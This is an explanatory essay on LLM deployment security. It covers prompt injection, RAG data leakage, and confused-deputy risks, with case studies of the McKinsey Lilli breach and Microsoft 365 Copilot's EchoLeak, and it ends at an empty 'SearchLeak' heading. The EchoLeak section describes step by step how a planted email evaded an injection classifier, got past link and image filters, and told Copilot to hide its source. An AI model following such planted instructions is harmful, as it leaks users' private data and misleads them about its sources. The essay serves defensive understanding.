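# Why organisations deploy LLM systems before they understand the security risks

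## How a prototype differs from a production system

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text and can be instructed in ordinary language. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, organisations have built LLMs into customer-service assistants, document search and software that carries out office tasks. The deployer is the organisation that puts such a system into use, whether or not it built the model, and the supplier is the company that sells the model or the finished product. A project usually begins with a prototype, which shows that the task is feasible using chosen data and trusted users. A production system is the version that real users rely on, with live data and live permissions. While turning the prototype into a production system, deployers often connect the software to mailboxes, customer files and payments before anyone has worked out what an attacker could do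 with it.

### How an LLM application is put together

An LLM produces text one token (roughly a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far. The surrounding software picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Harang (2024) explained the process this way in *Practical LLM Security*, a talk on the dozens of LLM systems that he and his colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA had helped to test and secure. Building an application on an LLM therefore consists largely of assembling its input text. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which draws on 20 case studies and a survey of 86 practitioners, reports that 70 per cent of production agents rely on prompting an off-the-shelf model without adjusting its weights.

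That input text comes from several sources, and applications label each part. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) presents a notation for writing down what a model receives, with four labels for chat systems. System messages hold the developer's instructions and descriptions of the available functions, user messages hold outside input, assistant messages hold the model's earlier output, and tool messages hold results from other software. The application joins all the messages into one sequence, with markers between them, before the model processes any of it. The template for *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026), a model for embodied agents, puts results from other software inside the user's message, between a pair of tags that show where they came from. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection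 (it may be worse)* (2025) that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data within that sequence.

An LLM's training data will not include an insurer's internal files, so the model cannot answer questions from them by itself. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a document collection and gives the model the passages it finds along with the user's question. *Securing RAG* (Ammann, Ott and colleagues, 2025) breaks the design into steps. In advance, the software splits the documents into chunks and turns each chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a user asks a question, the software converts it in the same way and finds the chunks with the closest embeddings. A second model may re-rank the results. The software then fills a template with the developer's instructions,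 the question and the chunks, and the LLM generates an answer from it.

A tool is a function outside the model that the system lets the model call, for example to send an email or change a record. The model calls it by producing text in an agreed format; ordinary software recognises the format, runs the function and adds the result to the sequence. An agent is an LLM system that chooses and carries out steps through tools. Harang distinguishes agents from simpler designs by what controls the order of steps. A plain chatbot runs the model once per message, and a basic RAG system always runs a search and then a generation step, because a programmer fixed that order. In an agent, the model's output selects the next tool and its parameters, and the loop repeats until the output signals that the task is finished. Text that enters the sequence can therefore change what the system does as well as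 what it writes. However, *Measuring Agents in Production* reports that 68 per cent of the agents it covers run at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the developer or user. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the system. In the indirect form, the attacker places it in content that the system reads, such as an email or web page, and needs no access to the system itself. David C gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in their CV telling a recruitment system's CV-scoring model to approve it. Jailbreaking usually means getting a model to break its safety policy. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) treats jailbreaking as one possible aim of prompt injection, along with others such as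 stealing data and misusing tools.

### The claims assistant

A hypothetical insurer wants help with claims. Its prototype is a RAG system over 200 documents that the claims team selected, mostly policy wordings and handling guides. Staff ask questions and read the answers. The trial goes well, and the insurer extends the system. The production version reads claimants' emails, searches all policy files, drafts replies for claims handlers to send, and approves small payments without a handler. The system is now an agent, though it may still use the same model.

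| | Prototype | Production system |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the input | Claims staff | Claimants, and anyone else who emails the claims address |
| Data within reach | 200 selected documents | All policy files |
| Permissions in use | Read access to those documents | A service account that opens every file and approves small payments |
| Where output goes | An employee's screen | Draft replies, the payment system, logs |
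| What persists | Nothing after the session | Emails and case notes that later searches return |

*Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), by the European Union's insurance authority, EIOPA, covers 347 insurers in 25 countries. Nearly two-thirds of them already use generative AI, but most are still at the proof-of-concept stage. *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that 38 per cent of respondents use RAG and that 84 of the 957 reported use cases involve agents, mainly in early development. Some agents are already in production, including chatbots that provide information on claims. An assistant that pays claims would be ahead of most of the sector, but insurers expect agents to spread in this area over the next three to five years.

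### What each change opens to an attacker

The most consequential change is in who writes the input. During the trial, an employee could have typed a direct prompt injection but gained very little, since they could already open the same 200 documents. Once the assistant reads the claims mailbox, anyone with an email address is a possible attacker. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) list email among the ways to deliver an indirect prompt injection, alongside web pages and text hidden in images, which insurers receive in large numbers. Six cyber security agencies from five countries describe the same route in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), where a phishing email causes a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. Harang defines an attacker on such systems as anyone who can get content into the model's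 input.

Giving a system access to more data creates a risk even when nobody injects anything. Harang limited his talk to problems that he and his colleagues had observed in deployed systems, and a recurring one arose in systems meant to search all of a company's documents. People set and maintain document permissions badly. That may matter little for years, because hardly anyone comes across a document they shouldn't be able to see, but a RAG system finds it in response to a simple question. Ammann and colleagues distinguish targeted leakage, where the attacker wants a particular fact, from opportunistic leakage, where the attacker collects passages in bulk and sorts through them later. A claimant who asks the insurer's assistant about a neighbour's policy would be attempting the targeted kind. The claims team could judge whether the original 200 documents it chose were safe to show, but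 nobody is going to check every policy file that way.

An attacker can also exploit the system's permissions. A fraudster cannot log in to the insurer's payment system, but the assistant can, and a fraudster who steers the assistant by email can use its access. Security engineers call this a confused deputy: a program tricked into misusing privileges that the attacker lacks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies illustrate the problem with a hypothetical procurement agent. To reduce friction, an organisation gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The audit log records these as routine actions by a trusted identity, which delays detection. The agent's broad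 access breaks the rule of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task needs. The claims assistant breaks the same rule, because its account can open every claimant's file even though it needs only one to answer a claimant.

Attackers can steal data through output that is sent outside the organisation. Harang describes a test in which a planted document made an assistant display a link whose address contained material from the user's session. A filter that should have removed the link missed it, and one click would have sent the material to an outside server. In the insurer's case, a handler who skims the draft reply may send another policyholder's details to the person who planted the instruction. Logs can also expose data, though less obviously. If they store full prompts, they also store the passages that the search retrieved, and the people who can read the logs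 may have no right to see the original files.

A production system keeps data between sessions. The prototype did not, so anything that went wrong in a session ended when the employee closed it. The live assistant files emails and case notes where later searches will find them, so an instruction that arrives in March can affect somebody else's claim in June. Greshake and colleagues warned that an injection copied into a system's memory could survive from one session to the next, and that an email assistant able to both read and send could spread one from user to user like a computer worm. Planted content can also do harm without containing instructions. Ammann and colleagues describe attackers who skew a system's answers by inserting manipulated documents that rank highly in a search. In one of Harang's cases, silently sharing a document with the victim was enough to get it into the search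 results.

An attacker can combine these paths. An email can carry the instruction, the service account can supply the data and the draft reply can deliver it, with each component working as intended. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that the same text may be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Good results from the prototype are therefore very weak evidence that the production version is secure, even if the model and its instructions have not changed. A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, what they can reach and what they could gain. The prototype's would have needed only a few lines, listing curious or disgruntled staff as the attackers, 200 documents within their reach and little to gain, and every line of it is wrong for the production system.

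### The warnings of 2022 and 2023

Most of this was public when firms began building. On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which text submitted for translation overrode the instruction to translate it. The next day the software developer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), and traced it to developers joining their own instructions and a stranger's text into a single string. On 15 September a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and users soon got it to disclose its instructions and post a threat against the president. A day later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison wrote that he knew of no reliable defence and wanted one before committing to ship this kind of software.

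The people who attacked the bot had typed to it directly. In February 2023 Greshake and colleagues showed that the attacker and the user could be different people. They demonstrated indirect prompt injection against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications. The demonstrations showed that the attacks were feasible, but not how often they would succeed or whether criminals would use them. Greshake and colleagues also complained that an "AI-integration race" was under way without adequate guardrails or safety evaluations.

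Government advice followed in August, when David C (2023) wrote in *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, for the NCSC, that understanding of LLMs was still "in beta". His main example closely resembles the claims assistant. A bank lets customers ask an LLM about their spending, and an attacker sends a customer a transaction request with an injection hidden in the reference field. When the customer next asks an innocent question, the assistant sends money to the attacker. He advised organisations to design the system so that they could accept the worst outcome its permissions allowed. He also suggested treating an LLM like any other beta product, which a careful firm might not allow to make transactions for its customers.

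By the autumn of 2023, a deployer could read for free what the attack was called, how it arrived and roughly what to do about it. But the NCSC wrote its blog post for cyber security professionals, so the people building claims software may not have read it. In December 2025, David C reported that even many security professionals with web experience still misunderstood prompt injection.

There are three main explanations for why firms deployed LLM systems before they understood the security risks, and more than one may apply to the same firm. Firms may skip ordinary security work, such as restricting access and tracing who can send data into a system, that would have exposed most of the danger. The weakness may lie in the model itself, so that even a firm that carefully follows established practice can't fix it. Or firms may understand the risk well enough and accept it because they expect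 to lose more by waiting than by being attacked.

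## The case that firms skip ordinary security work

The first explanation is that most failures of LLM systems happen because firms skip work that security teams have known how to do for decades, such as requiring a login, restricting accounts, updating old components and keeping databases off the public internet. An attacker who can open a database directly doesn't need to trick the assistant that uses it. On this view, the model matters mainly because it gives a firm a reason to put valuable data behind software built in a hurry.

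If this explanation is right, firms could prevent most breaches without new research, by putting LLM projects through the checks they already run on a payroll system. In *LLM in the Middle*, a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) observe that LLM systems inherit the threats facing ordinary software and add new ones. One of their examples of an inherited threat is a ChatGPT leak, in which problems in open-source components exposed the names, email addresses and payment details of active users.

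### How prototype shortcuts survive

Most shortcuts that developers take in a prototype are sensible at the time. They stay in place because the demonstration works and shows no sign that a safeguard is missing.

During the trial of the insurer's claims assistant, its developers gave the software one service account that could open all 200 documents, which every user was already allowed to read. When the insurer adds the policy files, the quickest change is to widen that account's access. The file store then receives every request from the same trusted program, whoever is asking, so its permissions for individual employees have no effect. The assistant can find more and gives better answers, so a test of answer quality would count the change as an improvement.

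The search index has a similar problem. RAG software copies text out of the original files, but the index doesn't record who may read that text unless developers also copy each file's access list. The software must then check the list at every search. Ammann and colleagues point out that such a check requires a system that authenticates users and sets permissions for each user and document. A prototype without individual logins can't perform it. They also warn that attackers can reconstruct the original text from embeddings with high accuracy, so the index needs as much protection as the files. Developers may overlook this because embeddings are long lists of numbers that don't look like customer records.

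Developers can also expose passwords and keys. A developer who wants the assistant to call the payment system may paste that system's key into the system message. The model can then repeat the key to anyone who finds the right prompt, much as the recruitment bot of 2022 disclosed its instructions. It is safer to keep the key in the ordinary software that runs the tool, so that the model never receives it. Developers made this kind of mistake before LLMs. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) lists credentials left in source code among the poor engineering practices behind application security risks.

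Teams don't notice missing logs during a trial because they are watching the screen. But if an insurer kept no record of retrieved passages and tool calls in production, it could not work out after an attack whose files the attacker had seen.

Some security shortcuts come from the software itself. Developers usually assemble LLM applications from open-source frameworks, and *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) warns that many of these were designed for local experimentation, without sufficient access control. An interface with no login is fairly harmless on a laptop that only the developer can reach, but anyone can use it if the developer copies the same configuration to a server with a public address.

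A security review before launch could catch all of this, when reviewers could still ask for a different design. After launch, staff already rely on the assistant, and restricting its account's access would make it noticeably less useful, so reviewers may get only a list of patches.

### 529 flaws in LLM software

Wang and colleagues provide the most evidence for this view. They searched GitHub, the code-sharing site, for popular, actively maintained projects used to build or run LLM systems. They collected reports of security flaws in those projects from public databases, security companies and huntr, a site that pays people for finding flaws in AI software. After removing duplicates, irrelevant reports and reports that predated ChatGPT, they read 597 by hand and kept 529, from 77 projects. Two researchers independently labelled the cause of each flaw, and a third settled disagreements. The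 two researchers' agreement was moderate at first (0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but rose to 0.91 after they clarified the categories.

They classed 431 of the flaws, or 81.5 per cent, as traditional, meaning they could occur in any software. The other 98 depended on something particular to LLM systems.

| Cause | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Traditional** | **431** | **81.5%** |
| Path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) | 121 | 22.9% |
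| Injection (getting software to run input as code or commands) | 91 | 17.2% |
| Improper access control | 76 | 14.4% |
| References under outside control, such as an address that the server is made to fetch | 43 | 8.1% |
| Other | 100 | 18.9% |
| **LLM-specific** | **98** | **18.5%** |
| Unsafe handling of model files, prompt templates and datasets | 54 | 10.2% |
| Unchecked model output | 24 | 4.5% |
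| Weak access control or components in LLM workflows | 16 | 3.0% |
| Distributed training | 4 | 0.8% |

Even the LLM-specific group includes many familiar flaws. The most common, with 28 cases, is loading a model file in a format that can run hidden code on the computer that opens it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the 16 workflow flaws have traditional causes. In one of them, a user of the monitoring platform Lunary could edit or delete prompts belonging to other organisations. Only the 24 cases of unchecked output involve an attacker steering what the model writes.

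*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) sorts GitHub's security advisories for LLM packages by a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. Code injection is the most common, with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection and unsafe loading of stored data with 22 each, and the paper finds no distinct LLM-specific weakness. The choice of catalogue may account for some of that result, because a flaw can be classed as code injection even when it involves a planted instruction that leads a model to write harmful code, which the application then runs. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) separates out the flaws that involve the model, and 65.9 per cent of them carry ordinary injection and execution labels. Flaws that involve the model had on average 28.8 per cent more critical instances than flaws across LLM software, and 35.1 per cent more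 than flaws in conventional software. So although most flaws in LLM software are conventional, the minority that involve the model may deserve more attention than their share suggests.

Wang and colleagues also used a search engine that indexes internet-connected servers to look for vulnerable LLM software. They found 63,243 LLM services that responded, and estimated from version numbers that 28,870 of them (45.6 per cent) had at least one publicly known flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify accounted for more than 90 per cent of the affected services. Among installations of RAGFlow, a framework for building RAG systems, 83.9 per cent were affected. Two RAGFlow flaws that let an attacker run any code on the server together affected 1,165 services. Version numbers can be misleading, and some of these servers probably belong to hobbyists, but operators could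 have prevented most of this exposure by installing an update or taking the service off the public internet.

Attackers have exploited at least one flaw of this type, CVE-2025-3248 in Langflow, a tool for building agents by connecting components on a screen. Langflow's function for checking submitted code ran parts of that code and did not require a login, so anyone who could reach the server could take control of it. The attack needed no prompt injection, and the flaw would have been just as serious in a tool without an LLM.

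### Microsoft's tests of its own products

Bullwinkel and colleagues belong to Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find their weaknesses. By October 2024 the team had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations. One was a video-processing service that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media component. The testers could upload a specially made video file that caused the server to send requests to internal resources that outsiders could not reach. The service's developers fixed this by updating the component and isolating it from the network, without needing to change the model.

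The team's wider advice also fits the view. It found that basic techniques often work as well as mathematically optimised attacks on a model, or better, and it repeats the security adage that "real hackers don't break in, they log in." It also found that testers who ignore the databases, filters and cloud resources around the model will probably miss important flaws.

The paper offers little evidence, though, about how often ordinary flaws decide an operation. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't count such cases, and only one of their five case studies, on FFmpeg, concerns an ordinary software flaw. The other four deal with harmful or biased output, scams and users in distress. The paper also describes an attack that needed both ordinary and LLM-specific weaknesses. The testers used prompt injection to discover the names of internal functions, planted further instructions that made the system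 write a script calling them, and ran the script to extract private user data. The seventh of the paper's eight lessons is that LLMs "amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones", a weaker claim than the view requires.

### The breach of McKinsey's Lilli

Lilli is McKinsey's internal assistant, a RAG system that uses the consulting firm's own research to answer questions. According to McKinsey's *Building Lilli at the speed of change*, a small team built a proof of concept in one week in March 2023. The first full version took about five weeks, 200 employees tested it for nearly a month, and the whole firm had access by October. McKinsey names security as one of five criteria for its technical decisions and mentions a team devoted to safety and security, but the test results it gives are improvements in answer quality.

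On 28 February 2026 CodeWall, a security start-up whose founder Paul Price is its only employee, pointed an AI agent at Lilli. CodeWall gives its own account of the attack in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses through which other software sends requests to Lilli. Twenty-two of them did not require a login, and one of those stored users' searches in a database. The developers had taken the standard precaution of keeping the search terms separate from the database command, but the software inserted the names of the data fields directly into it. Anyone who controlled those names could change what the command did, a flaw known as SQL injection. The database's error messages revealed a little more on each attempt, and after 15 rounds the agent was receiving live data.

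CodeWall claims that within two hours the agent could read and alter the entire production database. It lists 46.5 million chat messages in plain text, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. It also says the database held Lilli's system prompts, the developer's standing instructions to the model, so an attacker could have changed how the assistant answered every consultant in the firm. CodeWall says it emailed McKinsey on 1 March and that McKinsey closed the unprotected endpoints the next day.

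McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), dated 11 March, confirms a vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. It also says that an investigation supported by an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. The statement neither confirms nor disputes CodeWall's figures. The Financial Times article *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* quotes a person close to the firm as saying that the files themselves were stored separately and "never at risk". CodeWall's post, by contrast, mentions direct download addresses.

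The two accounts may be compatible on the main point. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), a commentary by someone with no access to McKinsey's systems, notes that CodeWall stresses what its agent could have reached, while McKinsey describes what its investigators found had been opened. The large totals might be counts of database rows rather than records that the agent retrieved, and CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof. The commentary also rejects CodeWall's claim that a changed prompt leaves no trace, because that depends on whether the firm logs database activity and keeps old versions of its settings. CodeWall sells automated security testing and benefits from a dramatic story, but Price told the technology news site The Stack that McKinsey's staff had corrected his post before publication. McKinsey's confirmation makes it fairly certain that a serious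 flaw existed, but CodeWall is the only source for the scale of the exposure.

The Lilli break-in supports the view that ordinary security failures are to blame. In CodeWall's account, the agent did not need to deceive the model, and Rajat Rai, a security director quoted by The Stack, called the flaws "Classic AppSec failures" (AppSec is short for application security). The LLM made the consequences worse because consultants had typed millions of messages to it, which were stored in one database along with its instructions.

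It is less clear that McKinsey skipped the work. Price said that the firm tests its systems rigorously, and that its own tools and outside testers had missed the database flaw for more than two years. A widely used free scanner missed it too. Most such tools mainly check the values that users enter rather than the field names, so a careful firm could have overlooked the flaw. The 22 endpoints without a login are harder to excuse because McKinsey's own documentation listed them.

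Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) describes a plainer case of neglect that came to light at about the same time. Three databases from the chatbots and voice agents of Sears Home Services, an American repair business, had no encryption and no password, which would have kept strangers out. They held 1.4 million audio recordings and 3.7 million chat transcripts, which included names, home addresses and repair details. Some recordings had continued after the customer's call ended and captured household noise. The security researcher Jeremiah Fowler discovered the databases, and the company secured them after he reported it.

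### A patched assistant still reads hostile text

Suppose the insurer does everything its security team asks. Handlers log in individually, the search respects their permissions, the components are up to date and no database is exposed to the internet. The assistant still has to read claimants' emails, so their text enters the model's input. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) traces this exposure to the design of RAG itself, because retrieved passages become part of the prompt. The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which began with an email, showed that updating the software leaves this route open. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that a developer must assume an LLM given untrusted input will produce arbitrary output.

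The objection also weakens the argument from the 529 flaws. Vulnerability databases mostly record faults that a project's maintainers can correct, and 348 of the 529 came from a site that pays people to find them. A model's general tendency to follow planted instructions doesn't belong to any one project and has no patch, so it is unlikely to appear as an entry. The 4.5 per cent is therefore the share of reported flaws that involved software mishandling the model's output, and it is very weak evidence of how often an attacker could manipulate a fully patched assistant.

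Defenders of the view reply that hostile text can only do harm that the surrounding software allows. The 24 flaws involving model output support them. In one, LlamaIndex, a library for connecting LLMs to data, ran model-written Python code without checking or isolating it. In another, a component of the LangChain framework passed model-written queries to a database without validating them. Long before LLMs existed, programmers were supposed to check untrusted input before running it, and they can apply the same rule to a model's output. Least privilege also helps, because an assistant that can access only one claimant's file cannot reveal another's, however well crafted the email is.

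Bullwinkel and colleagues expect prompt injection to be contained much as buffer overflows were. A buffer overflow is a flaw in which a program writes data beyond the memory reserved for it. These flaws were a serious problem in the early 2000s, and although developers never eliminated them, safer design and several layers of defence have since largely contained them. The hope is reasonable, but the comparison is weak in one respect. A programmer can state exactly what counts as an overflow, and software can check for it. SQL injection also has a dependable remedy, which Lilli's developers applied to the search terms but forgot to apply to the field names. Prompt injection has no equivalent, because models lack the security boundary that David C described.

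Least privilege also can't remove the access a task requires. If a fraudster's email gets the claims assistant to approve a small false claim, the assistant has used only the permissions the insurer meant it to have. The insurer can cap each payment, keep a record and investigate patterns afterwards, but this ordinary security work doesn't make the model better at distinguishing a claimant's story from an attacker's instruction.

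## The case that the weakness lies in the model itself

Supporters of the second explanation hold that an LLM can't reliably tell an instruction from the text it is working on. If so, a firm could do all the ordinary security work and an email could still redirect its system, because even the patched assistant has to read strangers' emails. Supporters also say firms don't anticipate this because prompt injection looks like an older problem that programmers have solved, so people who know the older problem expect the same kind of fix.

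### What a database can do that an LLM can't

The older problem is SQL injection, the flaw CodeWall reported in Lilli. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose the insurer's website lets customers type a claim number to check a claim's progress. A careless developer builds the command by joining fixed SQL to whatever the customer typed. The database receives a single string and uses the punctuation to separate the command from the claim number. A customer who types the right punctuation, followed by their own command, can get the database to run it.

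Developers prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the two parts separately. The application first sends a command with an empty slot:

`SELECT status FROM claims WHERE claim_number = ?`

The database works out the structure of the command before it handles any text from the customer. It then uses that text as the value for the slot and compares it with the claim numbers on file. If the customer typed a command, the database looks for a claim with that text as its number and finds none. David C points out that this works whatever the customer types, so nobody has to recognise an attack.

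*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, three American universities and elsewhere, gives a parallel from hardware. An operating system can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, which stops a processor from running data that has just arrived from outside. The protection is imperfect, since attackers learned to reuse code already in memory, but it removed the simplest method of attack.

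An LLM has no equivalent of the empty slot. The application can put the developer's instructions before the claimant's email, but the model doesn't turn those instructions into a fixed plan before it reads the email. It predicts each new token from a single sequence that contains the instructions, the email and the markers around it. A supplier can train a model to give priority to text marked as a system message, and the training may work most of the time, but it produces a learned tendency that unusual wording can disrupt. David C groups this training with detection filters and labels for untrusted text, as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology doesn't make. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, though this is a judgement about the technology rather than a proof.

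Deployers may not want a perfect boundary between instructions and data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* observes that agents are useful partly because they act on what they read. An agent may learn how to use an online service from the service's own web page, which means following instructions found in data. A stricter system would have to identify each new instruction and decide whether to follow it, and nobody has a dependable rule for that decision. Separating the two also wouldn't stop every attack. An email to the insurer that gives a false bank account number contains no instruction, yet the assistant may copy the number into a payment.

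Willison and David C agree about the cause of prompt injection but differ over comparing it to SQL injection. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection because the two share an underlying problem. David C calls the comparison dangerous because a security team that treats prompt injection like SQL injection will look for the equivalent of a parameterised query, and may believe a supplier who claims to sell one. He advises firms to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Willison adds that developers who confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking also miss the problem, because they tend to think the worst outcome is a chatbot that embarrasses its supplier and decide that it doesn't concern them.

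These misunderstandings would help to explain why competent firms deploy too early. They already have a process for dealing with "injection", but it relies on a remedy that doesn't exist for LLMs. David C also fears a wave of attacks like the one involving SQL injection, as firms add generative AI to most of their applications. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had dealt with the risk, and it took a decade of breaches to produce safer defaults. If he is right about the technology, the new wave could be harder to end, because the earlier one ended when developers adopted a fix that worked.

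### An assistant that can't tell who is asking

David C proposes that firms stop treating prompt injection as a kind of code injection and think of the LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". An ordinary confused deputy may lack only a simple check. For example, the insurer might have a printing service with access to every file. When a clerk asks for a file she isn't allowed to open, the service prints it because it checks its own permissions instead of hers. The insurer can fix this by making the service check the clerk's permissions, which works because each request comes from an identifiable person.

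The claims assistant makes that check much harder. The model processes the developer's instructions, a handler's question and a claimant's email together, so when it produces a call to the payment system, the call doesn't show which of them caused it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains why it is hard to track this with labels. Engineers can label each input with its source, but they don't know which inputs shaped the output, so they have to give the output every label. After a few steps everything carries every label, and the labels no longer help anyone decide what to allow.

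David C therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker has direct access to any tool the model can call. He also endorses a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which an LLM that processes a party's information should have only that party's privileges. Under this rule, the insurer's assistant couldn't approve payments while reading a claimant's email, because claimants can't approve them. Approving small payments without a handler was one of the reasons for extending the prototype. Some designs restore part of the lost functionality. Where none of them reduces the risk enough, David C says, the task may not be a good use for an LLM.

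### The lethal trifecta

Willison offers deployers a quicker test, which he calls the lethal trifecta. A system is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can use the untrusted content to instruct the model to collect the private data and send it out. If any one of the three is missing, this attack can't work, however readily the model follows the attacker's instructions.

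The outward channel is the easiest part to overlook. The link in Harang's test needed no email tool, and an assistant can leak data through an image in the same way. Some tools supply all three parts at once. Willison's example is GitHub's connector for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for attaching tools to LLMs. It could read public issue reports that anyone can file, open private code repositories, and publish proposed code changes.

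The insurer's assistant has all three parts too, since its draft replies can carry data out once a handler sends them. Willison's test covers only data theft, though. An attacker who wants a false claim paid doesn't need any data to leave, so a system could pass the test and the insurer could still lose money.

Willison lists 14 products in which he saw this kind of attack between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q and Slack, and adds three reported in the weeks before he wrote. A weakness found in so many companies' products is unlikely to come from one team's carelessness. He notes that suppliers fixed almost all of these cases promptly, usually by closing the channel through which the data left. The models would still follow planted instructions, so adding another outward channel could expose the weakness again. Customers who combine tools from several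 suppliers may create such a channel themselves, and no single supplier can close it for them.

The same list can also support the first explanation. If suppliers could fix these products by closing an outward channel, an ordinary check of such channels before launch might have prevented the thefts. EchoLeak, one of the three recent cases, is a good test of the two explanations because Microsoft had done a fair amount of that checking.

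### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a RAG assistant that searches an employee's mailbox, files, Teams chats and internal sites. In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research department, reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal data through Copilot by sending an employee one email. The attack was "zero-click", meaning that the victim didn't have to open an attachment or follow a link. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the same attack from public material, without reproducing it.

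The attack began when the email reached the employee's mailbox, which Copilot could search. Microsoft had a classifier, a model trained to recognise prompt injections, that should have kept the message away from the LLM. The researchers worded their instructions as if for the employee and never mentioned an assistant, and the classifier let the email through. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training examples. More examples may not be enough, because ordinary office email is also full of people telling other people to do things.

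Next, the employee asked Copilot a question, and Copilot's search returned the email. The researchers had made this more likely by writing a long email that the software would split into many chunks, each presented as guidance on a different workplace topic. In their tests, questions on various subjects retrieved it. The search put the outsider's email into the same prompt as internal documents. Two access controls applied, and both worked as Microsoft intended. Outsiders couldn't use Copilot, and Copilot could read only what the employee could read. Neither helped, because the employee was asking the question and was entitled to the data.

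The planted instructions then made the model pick out the most sensitive material in its input and add it to a web address on the attacker's server. Requesting that address would send the data to the attacker, since servers log requested addresses. Copilot had a filter that removed links to outside sites from its answers. Chat software usually writes links in Markdown, a plain-text notation for formatting. The filter recognised the common Markdown form for links but missed a less common one that lists the address separately. At this point the researchers could steal data if the employee clicked a link.

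To avoid needing a click, they had the model produce an image, because a browser fetches images automatically. The link filter also missed the less common form for images. The last safeguard was the page's content security policy, a list of sites from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but Microsoft's SharePoint and Teams services were. The researchers found a SharePoint service that would fetch an outside address on the browser's behalf, but only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a Teams service that did the same without an invitation. The browser contacted an approved Microsoft address, and Microsoft's server passed the data to the attacker.

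The employee would probably have noticed nothing. Copilot normally refers to the sources it used for an answer, but the model followed an instruction in the email not to mention it.

Two of these failures were ordinary mistakes. Microsoft's filter didn't cover all of Markdown, and its list of approved sites included a service that would fetch anything. A complete filter would have blocked both the link and the image, while a tighter list would have blocked only the image. Ravia describes the chain as a mixture of traditional and AI vulnerabilities, and Microsoft could have stopped it without changing the model. But the ordinary mistakes mattered only because the model had already followed an attacker's instructions and collected the data. Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

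EchoLeak weakens the first explanation most for Microsoft's customers. To the best of Ravia's knowledge, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack, so even a firm that had skipped no precautions was exposed. Aim Security sells protection against such attacks and gains from presenting them as a new threat that existing tools miss. Ravia proposes the name "LLM scope violation" for an outsider's text that gets a model to use insiders' data, though Willison doubts that this needs its own name. But the technical account is detailed, and Microsoft accepted the report and fixed the product.

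According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began repairing the flaw in the spring, deployed a fix on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June 2025, and customers did not need to do anything. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces the public record, which lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 and gives two severity scores out of ten: 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both treated the loss of confidential data as severe, but Microsoft also counted effects beyond the vulnerable component and a small risk of altered data, which made its score higher.

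Nobody has reported a criminal use of EchoLeak. Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. On 14 June 2025 the US cyber security agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation, but noted that attackers could automate the attack. Outsiders can do little to check this, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers.

### SearchLeak

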